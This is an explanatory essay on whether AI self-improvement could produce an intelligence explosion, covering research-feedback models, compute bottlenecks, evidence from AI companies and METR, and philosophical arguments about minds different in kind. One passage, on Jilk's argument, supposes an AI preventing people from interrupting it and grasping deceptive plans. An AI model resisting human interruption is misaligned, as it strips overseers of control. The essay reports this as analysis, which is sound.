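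He is probably right, but one of his own examples shows how progress can continue anyway. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, but the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Human researchers take decades to raise and train. If AI systems did the research, each improvement in software would let the same chips run more researchers, so the workforce could grow as fast as the software improved. Progress would depend on whether the workforce grew fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty.

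Economists have a simple model for this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. The growth rate of *A* is then

growth rate = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the benefit of extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is less than 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) gives the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a doubling of efficiency halves the rate of progress that a fixed workforce can achieve.

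Once AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes a constant times *A*^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1 and a first doubling that takes one year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
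|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same length | 10 years |
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 20.2 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.2 for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible, so *r* has to fall at some point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how feedback strong enough to amplify itself can stop doing so as research gets harder. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows from the start, but efficiency still grows a thousandfold in about twenty years. Progress therefore needs *r* > 1 to accelerate, but Chalmers's argument could succeed even if *r* were below 1.

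Progress could also be fast at first whatever the value of *r*, because automation would suddenly enlarge the workforce. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI agents in one set of research tests used around 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than current systems.

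The model avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by using efficiency, a quantity we can multiply. If software becomes twice as efficient, it does the same work with half the computing power, so the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. But running more copies doesn't make the researcher more intelligent. If all the gains were like this, *r* > 1 would give an explosion in the number of AI systems with no rise in intelligence by Chalmers's definition.

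Better software can also let developers train a more capable system on the same chips. To fit this into the model, GovAI has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption it calls potentially questionable. This assumption is close to the proportionality thesis itself, so a high value of *r* cannot be independent evidence for the thesis. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, better technology increases the amount of research done per unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do, and each effect has its own strength.

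### Estimates of *r*

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using historical data from three areas of AI research, they estimated central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1, so the data from the other two areas are compatible with progress that slows down. Ho and Whitfill thought the existing evidence was weaker than most people realized.

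GovAI uses the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how much full automation might speed up progress. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at the current rate would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

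The value of λ is surprising because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, λ should be below 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same would only lengthen the 17 months to about 23, and the uncertainty about *r* matters far more.

The true *r* may be lower than these estimates. Researchers made their discoveries while computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves performance much more when developers have a lot of computing power than when they have little. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would hardly grow, so ideas like this might be worth less.

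Other considerations suggest a higher value. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also treat greater capability as equivalent to more workers, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, an increase in capability could add more to research than these estimates assume, which is roughly Chalmers's point about Turing.

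Two further problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers in each field, so their results depend on where they drew the field's boundary. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and those tests are weak evidence about how research would go with millions of AI researchers and far faster growth.

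### Computing power for experiments

The model with *r* includes only researchers as an input to research, and leaves out the chips they usually need to test new ideas about AI. In an explosion driven by software, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays roughly fixed. Astronomers have a similar problem with telescopes. More astronomers can choose better targets and analyse the images more carefully, but they can't get more nights of observation.

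How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and research effort approaches a ceiling.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about 12 days, which most people would still call an explosion. But progress could not keep accelerating, and it would slow down as ideas became harder to find. Forethought also quotes the research organization Epoch AI, which argued that if σ is below 1, any acceleration would last only until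 computing power ran short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, which an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues had found possible on mixed evidence. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

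Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests the opposite. They counted experiments nearly as large as the largest models, instead of raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. Such experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, because the largest models were growing. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

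Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on the computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

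A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* criticized the bottleneck formula for treating labour and computing power symmetrically. Under the formula, if unlimited labour soon stops helping, unlimited computing power must soon stop helping too. By that reasoning, an AI company with its current staff, but only one man with an abacus for computing power, could predict that modern chips would speed up its research only about fourfold, which is absurd. The example is a good reason to distrust the formula over very large changes, but it doesn't rule out that a fixed supply of chips would slow research.

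Another reply is that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If a doubling of efficiency allows twice as many experiments and twice as many researchers, experiments keep pace with researchers, and an explosion again requires only that *r* exceed 1.

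Better algorithms let developers run more experiments of a fixed size, but not if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model. As Whitfill and Wu note, the size of the newest model and the size of the experiments then grow in the same proportion, so the number of useful experiments stays the same. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at this. But a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have seen little reason to adopt the transformer.

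## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most estimates of *r* use data from years when people did nearly all the research. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over a growing share of the work at the companies that build them, so researchers can now look for the feedback directly. The evidence suggests that AI has sped up AI research, but it does not yet show that each gain produces another at least as large.

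### Counting code and tasks

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. In the same figures, output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in those years Anthropic built its first models and made them much more capable. Extra code also has to go through slower steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

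In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

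Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Even if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude does that part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go about 35% faster. But agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also add work instead of replacing it. If people complete 100 tasks and agents complete 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, the agents lead 26% of the total without saving anyone time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August,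 so they could easily do many extra tasks of this kind.

OpenAI's figures have the same weakness. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports these figures, warns that the company's computing power had also grown significantly and that research as a whole will probably speed up less than the counts suggest.

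### Engineering and judgement

OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents became more successful between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

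A test outside the companies found a similar gap between engineering and judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

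The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. However, the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, often close to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study. The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approaches. Two papers are also a very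 small sample, though a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

How much this matters for an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI progress needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents have already beaten human experts at tasks with a clear score, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. If most progress comes from thousands of improvements like that, agents could drive it without good judgement about what to study. If progress depends on occasional new ideas such as the transformer, agents will keep needing people until their judgement improves. Some evidence suggests it is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from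 50% for the models of 2025.

### The speed of progress

None of these measures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. It published the results in November 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them. METR compared the scores of Anthropic's successive models, including three unreleased ones, and found that the trend became about twice as steep around October 2025. Its best estimate was that, on tasks that are easy to measure, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

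The scores were on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. Each extra point corresponds to roughly the same percentage increase in the computing power used for training, so a doubling in the pace of progress means more than it would on an arbitrary scale. If a year's progress had been equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would make it equivalent to a hundredfold increase.

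METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. New staff, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself.

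That matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, did not report a doubling either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the new results show that Anthropic has already passed a doubling. METR's range is consistent with either view.

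Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from appearing to be ahead, but it also has a reason to understate the speed-up if a doubling brings new obligations. Some insiders are worried by the pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

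How fast progress appears also depends heavily on whether unreleased models are counted. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. That was the evidence most outsiders had in September, when the writer Ramez Naam set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

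Staff estimates are less reliable than test scores. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı* reports that Anthropic staff estimated productivity gains as high as twelvefold in informal surveys, but that METR did not treat this as firm evidence. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

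AI could make researchers much more productive and still only double the rate of progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. If research normally supplies half of each year's progress, its contribution has to triple for the total to double, and the amount of research may have to grow even more because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Linch concludes that the doubling understates how much AI helps researchers. But the same gap makes an intelligence explosion less likely, because a large increase in research produces only a modest increase in progress.

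### Whether the gains sustain themselves

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating. If AI doubled the speed of research and later models added nothing more, progress would only continue at the new pace. On METR's graph, an explosion would look like a line that kept getting steeper. So far, METR has reported one change of slope.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for the acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that AI would keep speeding up progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In simplified form, the condition is

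*r* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *r* is the same ratio as before, *b* is the proportional gain in research effort from a model one index point better, and *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The paper sets *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, and estimates *c* at 6.5. So *b* must be more than about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive.

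The paper then makes a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% per point. The threshold may also be too high. The paper cites another estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% gain per point would exceed it. The paper predicts that the gain per point will rise, and does not rule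 out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration might also be brief, which the paper calls a growth spurt. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others will become the bottleneck and progress will slow again. Progress could also stay narrow, with AI becoming much better at improving algorithms but not at work where success is harder to check. That would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

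The speed of progress is an unreliable sign of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance when a company simply spends more, and that it can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. The paper proposes measuring how much of each improvement carries over into the next system, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

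### Testing the capacity to create intelligence

Chalmers's argument depends on how good a system a machine can create, and this could be tested more directly. Two models, one scoring five points higher than the other on the index, would each develop a successor with the same chips, data, time and human help. If the proportionality thesis is true and the index is a fair measure of intelligence, the better model's successor should score at least five points higher than the other successor. If it scores only two points higher, the advantage is shrinking from one generation to the next. Extra code or extra tasks would matter in this test only if they led to a better successor.

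AI systems have already helped to train other AI models. A benchmark called PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed amount of time to improve small language models, and OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But Good's argument depends on a machine that can build something better than itself, and these examples don't show that, because the small models are weaker than the AI systems that worked on them.

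A full version of the test would be very expensive because it would require training at least two leading models to compare them. Companies could use smaller models, but the results might not hold at full scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. It also proposes randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The managers' answers would be open to the same doubts as other staff surveys. Companies could also publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI researchers, since the paper found no data on this.

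## Would the explosion produce minds different in kind?

Chalmers's argument doesn't require the machines to think differently from people. He points out that the capacities that feed an explosion need to rise together only within one type of system, which might be a single family of architectures. Every machine from AI+ to AI++ could belong to a human-like family and differ from its predecessor only in speed, size and efficiency. But the machines could also leave that family at any generation through hill-leaping, in which a designer goes straight to a distant design.

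The answer therefore depends largely on how much human-like minds could achieve just by running faster and in greater numbers, and on whether better architectures exist to be found.

### Speed and numbers

McDermott doubted that AI++ was possible at all. Chalmers answered by imagining a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being could exist even if there were no better methods of thinking left to find, because it could consist entirely of human-like minds running on fast hardware.

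People could not keep up with this being, but its thoughts need not be strange. If it matches 300 scientists, each second of its work contains 1,500 years of one person's thinking. A historian who could review a year's thinking in a day would need about four years to review one second of that work, but could still follow any page of the record.

A large enough number of human minds might also achieve a great deal. In the chapter *Forms of Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a planet called MegaEarth with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that output grows in proportion to population. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and produced Newton, but today's much larger population has not produced proportionally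 more geniuses, perhaps because scientists can absorb only so much new work. Another commenter thinks that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. On either explanation, MegaEarth would achieve less than its population suggests.

Bostrom adds that a group could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a single mind, which he thinks might be a quality superintelligence. If the members of a committee could use one another's memories as directly as their own, they would be much less like a group of separate people. If he is right, an explosion that began by adding more minds of the human kind could end up producing a different kind of mind, even if nobody set out to design one.

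### Would anyone see it happen?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, one of the four wholehearted supporters in the symposium, asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world and compares its members' experience with that of the humans outside.

If faster hardware speeds up a society of minds and its virtual surroundings equally, its members notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra hardware runs more minds instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. Humans outside could at first record what the society did and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas. Hutter doubts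 that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither the society's members nor the humans outside experience one.

That story assumes the society stays within a fixed amount of matter. If it kept turning more matter into computers, people would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter thinks they would lose.

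He also argues from information theory that the more efficient an advanced society became, the more its activity might look like noise from outside. Such a society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. But a compressed film also looks like noise, and anybody can watch it once a program unpacks it. People could therefore lose access to a society's thoughts even if those thoughts were entirely human.

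Chalmers thinks an explosion would be easier to notice than Hutter suggests. Even a society that stayed within a fixed amount of matter would probably affect the world around it. Its members could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and changes in their algorithms would produce qualitative differences that they could detect.

Chalmers agrees with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Many AI programs find better answers the longer they run. A chess program on faster hardware can look further ahead in the same ten minutes, and an opponent who sees only its moves can't tell whether the hardware or the algorithm has improved. This is a problem for Chalmers because he measures intelligence by behaviour but does not count speed as intelligence. He proposes separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms as well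 as possible, and then simply deciding which to call an increase in intelligence.

Speed also has a drawback. If an agent speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has longer to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. For Chalmers's being, one second is like five years, so a day-long experiment would feel like a wait of about 430,000 years. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from limited information.

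Intelligence may have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player with a perfect strategy cannot improve by becoming more intelligent. Hutter's mathematical theory includes a much more general perfect agent, AIXI, although no real computer could run it. Minds that had reached such a limit would differ only in speed and information. If humans were already close to it, they could replay the society's affairs in slow motion and understand them. Hutter doubts that humans are so close, since they are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason why the progression from dogs to humans should stop there.

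### Talents that nobody has

The comparison with animals is also Bostrom's main evidence that architecture matters. Human brains probably have less raw computing power than those of elephants and whales, so he thinks computing power cannot fully explain the human advantage. Cooperation cannot fully explain it either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many highly developed human abilities that ants in large societies and intensively trained chimpanzees and dolphins lack. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in quality of intelligence as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

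The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they seem. A band of thirty people inherits a language and techniques that thousands of earlier people developed, so the example shows only that people don't need a large society around them now. The trained chimpanzees are better evidence, because they have had some access to human culture and have not acquired human abilities.

Bostrom's other evidence comes from people who lack a particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognize a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but do well in other areas. Such cases suggest that some abilities need specialized circuits as well as general brainpower. Bostrom infers that there may be talents for which no human has the circuits, and that a mind with one of these talents could be far more capable than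 we are, even with no more computing power than a human brain.

This part of Bostrom's argument bears most directly on Shanahan's test. A mind with a talent that all humans lack would have an advantage that didn't come from being faster, larger or more numerous. But a person can lack a talent that others have without this proving that everyone lacks some further talent of comparable value. Humans certainly lack some talents, such as bats' sonar, but sonar would not make anyone superintelligent. Bostrom's argument requires a talent as useful as language, and he can describe it only by what it would achieve.

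Bostrom says a mind different in kind would help with problems whose many parts depend on one another, so that nobody can check one part of a solution without having the rest. Adding more people doesn't help much with these problems. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce anything equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He speculates that philosophy has made such slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. But progress may also be slow because some philosophical questions have no answer or are badly put.

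Shanahan's test makes more sense if it covers only what an enlarged human mind could achieve by thinking about the problem itself, not by executing a program by hand. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every step of any computer program, including one that ran a superintelligence. A critic could therefore object that differences in quality are only differences in speed, because a fast enough human could do whatever the superintelligence does. If executing the program by hand counted, no program could ever pass the test. But the person would be doing the work of a computer chip and might understand nothing of the result.

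### From apes to humans

Bostrom's argument would be stronger if the step from apes to humans had produced a difference in kind. Charles Darwin thought human and animal minds differ only in degree. According to *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate*, he also argued that if there were a break between them, evolution by natural selection could not have produced the human mind.

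*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) accepts that humans and other animals are biologically continuous but argues that their minds are not. It claims that humans come much closer than any other animal to being what the AI pioneer Allen Newell called a physical symbol system, which combines symbols according to rules. Someone who understands "Anna is taller than Ben" also understands "Ben is taller than Anna", and can apply the same relation to trees or salaries. People can also compare relations, such as seeing that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot.

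Experiments on sameness show how hard it is to tell whether an animal can do this. Pigeons and baboons can learn to distinguish a display of sixteen identical icons from one of sixteen different icons, but they do much worse when the display has only two. Two icons can be the same just as sixteen can, so this suggests that the animals respond to how varied the display looks rather than grasping "same" and "different".

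Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, reports that most of the published commentaries on the paper opposed it vigorously. Several cited dolphins and birds that seem to handle relations flexibly. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare children to think about relations. Animals with the same experiences might do better, so their laboratory failures may partly reflect their upbringing.

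Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, instead attributed the gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of small steps where we now see one large one. He also thought it premature to trace the whole difference to a single trait. In reply, Penn and colleagues maintained that the break is profound, and concluded that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries. Darwin did at least call the difference "enormous", in a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd?*.

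Evidence about brains favours continuity. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Herculano-Houzel's later counts also weaken Bostrom's point about elephants. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. Whales may be a better example for Bostrom, since another team estimated that the pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex.

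Human minds could differ sharply from those of other animals, as Penn and colleagues argue, even if the human brain is an enlarged primate brain built on no new principle, as Herculano-Houzel argues. Just as steadily heated water eventually boils, a steadily growing brain might reach a size at which it could suddenly represent relations between relations. Psychologists might reasonably call this change a difference in kind, but it would not be one by Shanahan's test, because enlarging an ape's brain would have been enough to produce it.

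### What one step can support

If Penn and colleagues are right, the step from apes to humans shows that a physical system can come to think in a way its ancestors could not, and that natural selection can produce this change without foresight. This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea that machines could take another such step.

The step from apes to humans is little evidence of how likely another step is, because it is a single case. The objection to Chalmers's evolutionary argument also applies here, since we would find the step in our past however rare it was. There may also be no further step to take. A programmable computer differs in kind from a calculator, but later computers have mostly been faster and had more memory. The ability to combine symbols freely could be a similar threshold, with apes on one side and humans and superintelligent machines on the other.

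The comparison also doesn't show how large a step could be. Bostrom notes that human brains are only about three and a half times as large as chimpanzee brains, and that minor changes in size and wiring had enormous effects. He expects the far greater changes possible in machines to matter even more. But evolution made many other changes to brain size and wiring that led to nothing like language, and we notice the human ones because of their results.

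### A shared faculty of concepts

Jilk (2017) argues in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* that any AI able to keep an uncontrolled intelligence explosion going must have a faculty of concepts and language that works much as ours does. If he is right, the machines in such an explosion would resemble humans to some degree.

He means an ability that joins words to a rich background of experience, so that each can call up the other. A person who walks past a building may think "bank", then "mortgage", then remember that a payment is due. The words are separate symbols that can be used in logical reasoning, while the experience behind them is graded and overlapping, with no sharp line between things like banks and other buildings.

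To keep an explosion going without human help, an AI has to design its own successors. Most of what people know about chips and materials is in words and diagrams, which an AI could not use without a faculty for understanding them. Such an AI might read the equations containing the speed of light, but to use them in the world it would need to know what light is and how to recognize the instruments that measure it. It would have to rediscover much of human knowledge by itself, which took humans about 100,000 years. Jilk expects that even a much faster learner would need a long time.

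The AI would also have to stop people from interrupting it, so it would need to understand human plans, including deceptive ones. His example is the Allies hiding from Germany that they had broken the Enigma code.

Neither argument applies to a controlled explosion, in which people help and are willing to let it continue. Jilk also admits that an AI might find a shortcut to knowledge that humans missed, though he thinks this would take extraordinary luck. He is less convincing when he sets aside an explosion that happens entirely in software because it would have no effects in the outside world. AI agents that now help with AI research work mostly in software, and their results affect the outside world because people use them.

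His argument about human knowledge fits what has happened since 2017, when he wrote that no AI had such a faculty. Today's research agents run on language models, which learned from vast amounts of human writing. It is less clear whether these models have the faculty he describes, because he requires words to connect with experience of the world, and many of the models learned from little except text.

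Even if Jilk is right, a shared faculty does not rule out a difference in kind. He claims only that the faculty is a minimum, and he allows that an AI might do most of its thinking in some other way and use its human-like concepts when needed. Humans share colour vision and face recognition with monkeys, but human thought as a whole is not monkey-like. The human-like faculty would matter most early in the series, while the machines still depended on what people had written. Later machines might need it mainly for dealing with people.

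### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call it a mistake to expect AI to rise on a single scale through the human level to superintelligence. They build on a criticism by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes current chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different overall scores. Human intelligence is only one pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sense electric fields in water, but we seldom count these failures against our general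 intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the least familiar that people have met so far. Their main example is image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a strawberry as a toy poodle. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 found that classifiers respond consistently to features of images that people cannot see, which counts against critics' conclusion that classifiers have no real grasp of what they label. Their mistakes look absurd to us, much as our optical illusions might to a creature that didn't experience them.

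This view is a problem for Chalmers, because intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it is not a single quantity. Some comparisons do not need a single scale, though. A new machine that can do everything the old one could, and more, is better however we weight the tasks. Chalmers's version of the argument without the word "intelligence" also survives, but his correlation obstacle becomes more serious, because in strange minds other abilities may not improve along with the one that amplifies itself. Research agents that can do all the engineering for a study but abandon good ideas after weak tests already have uneven abilities of this kind.

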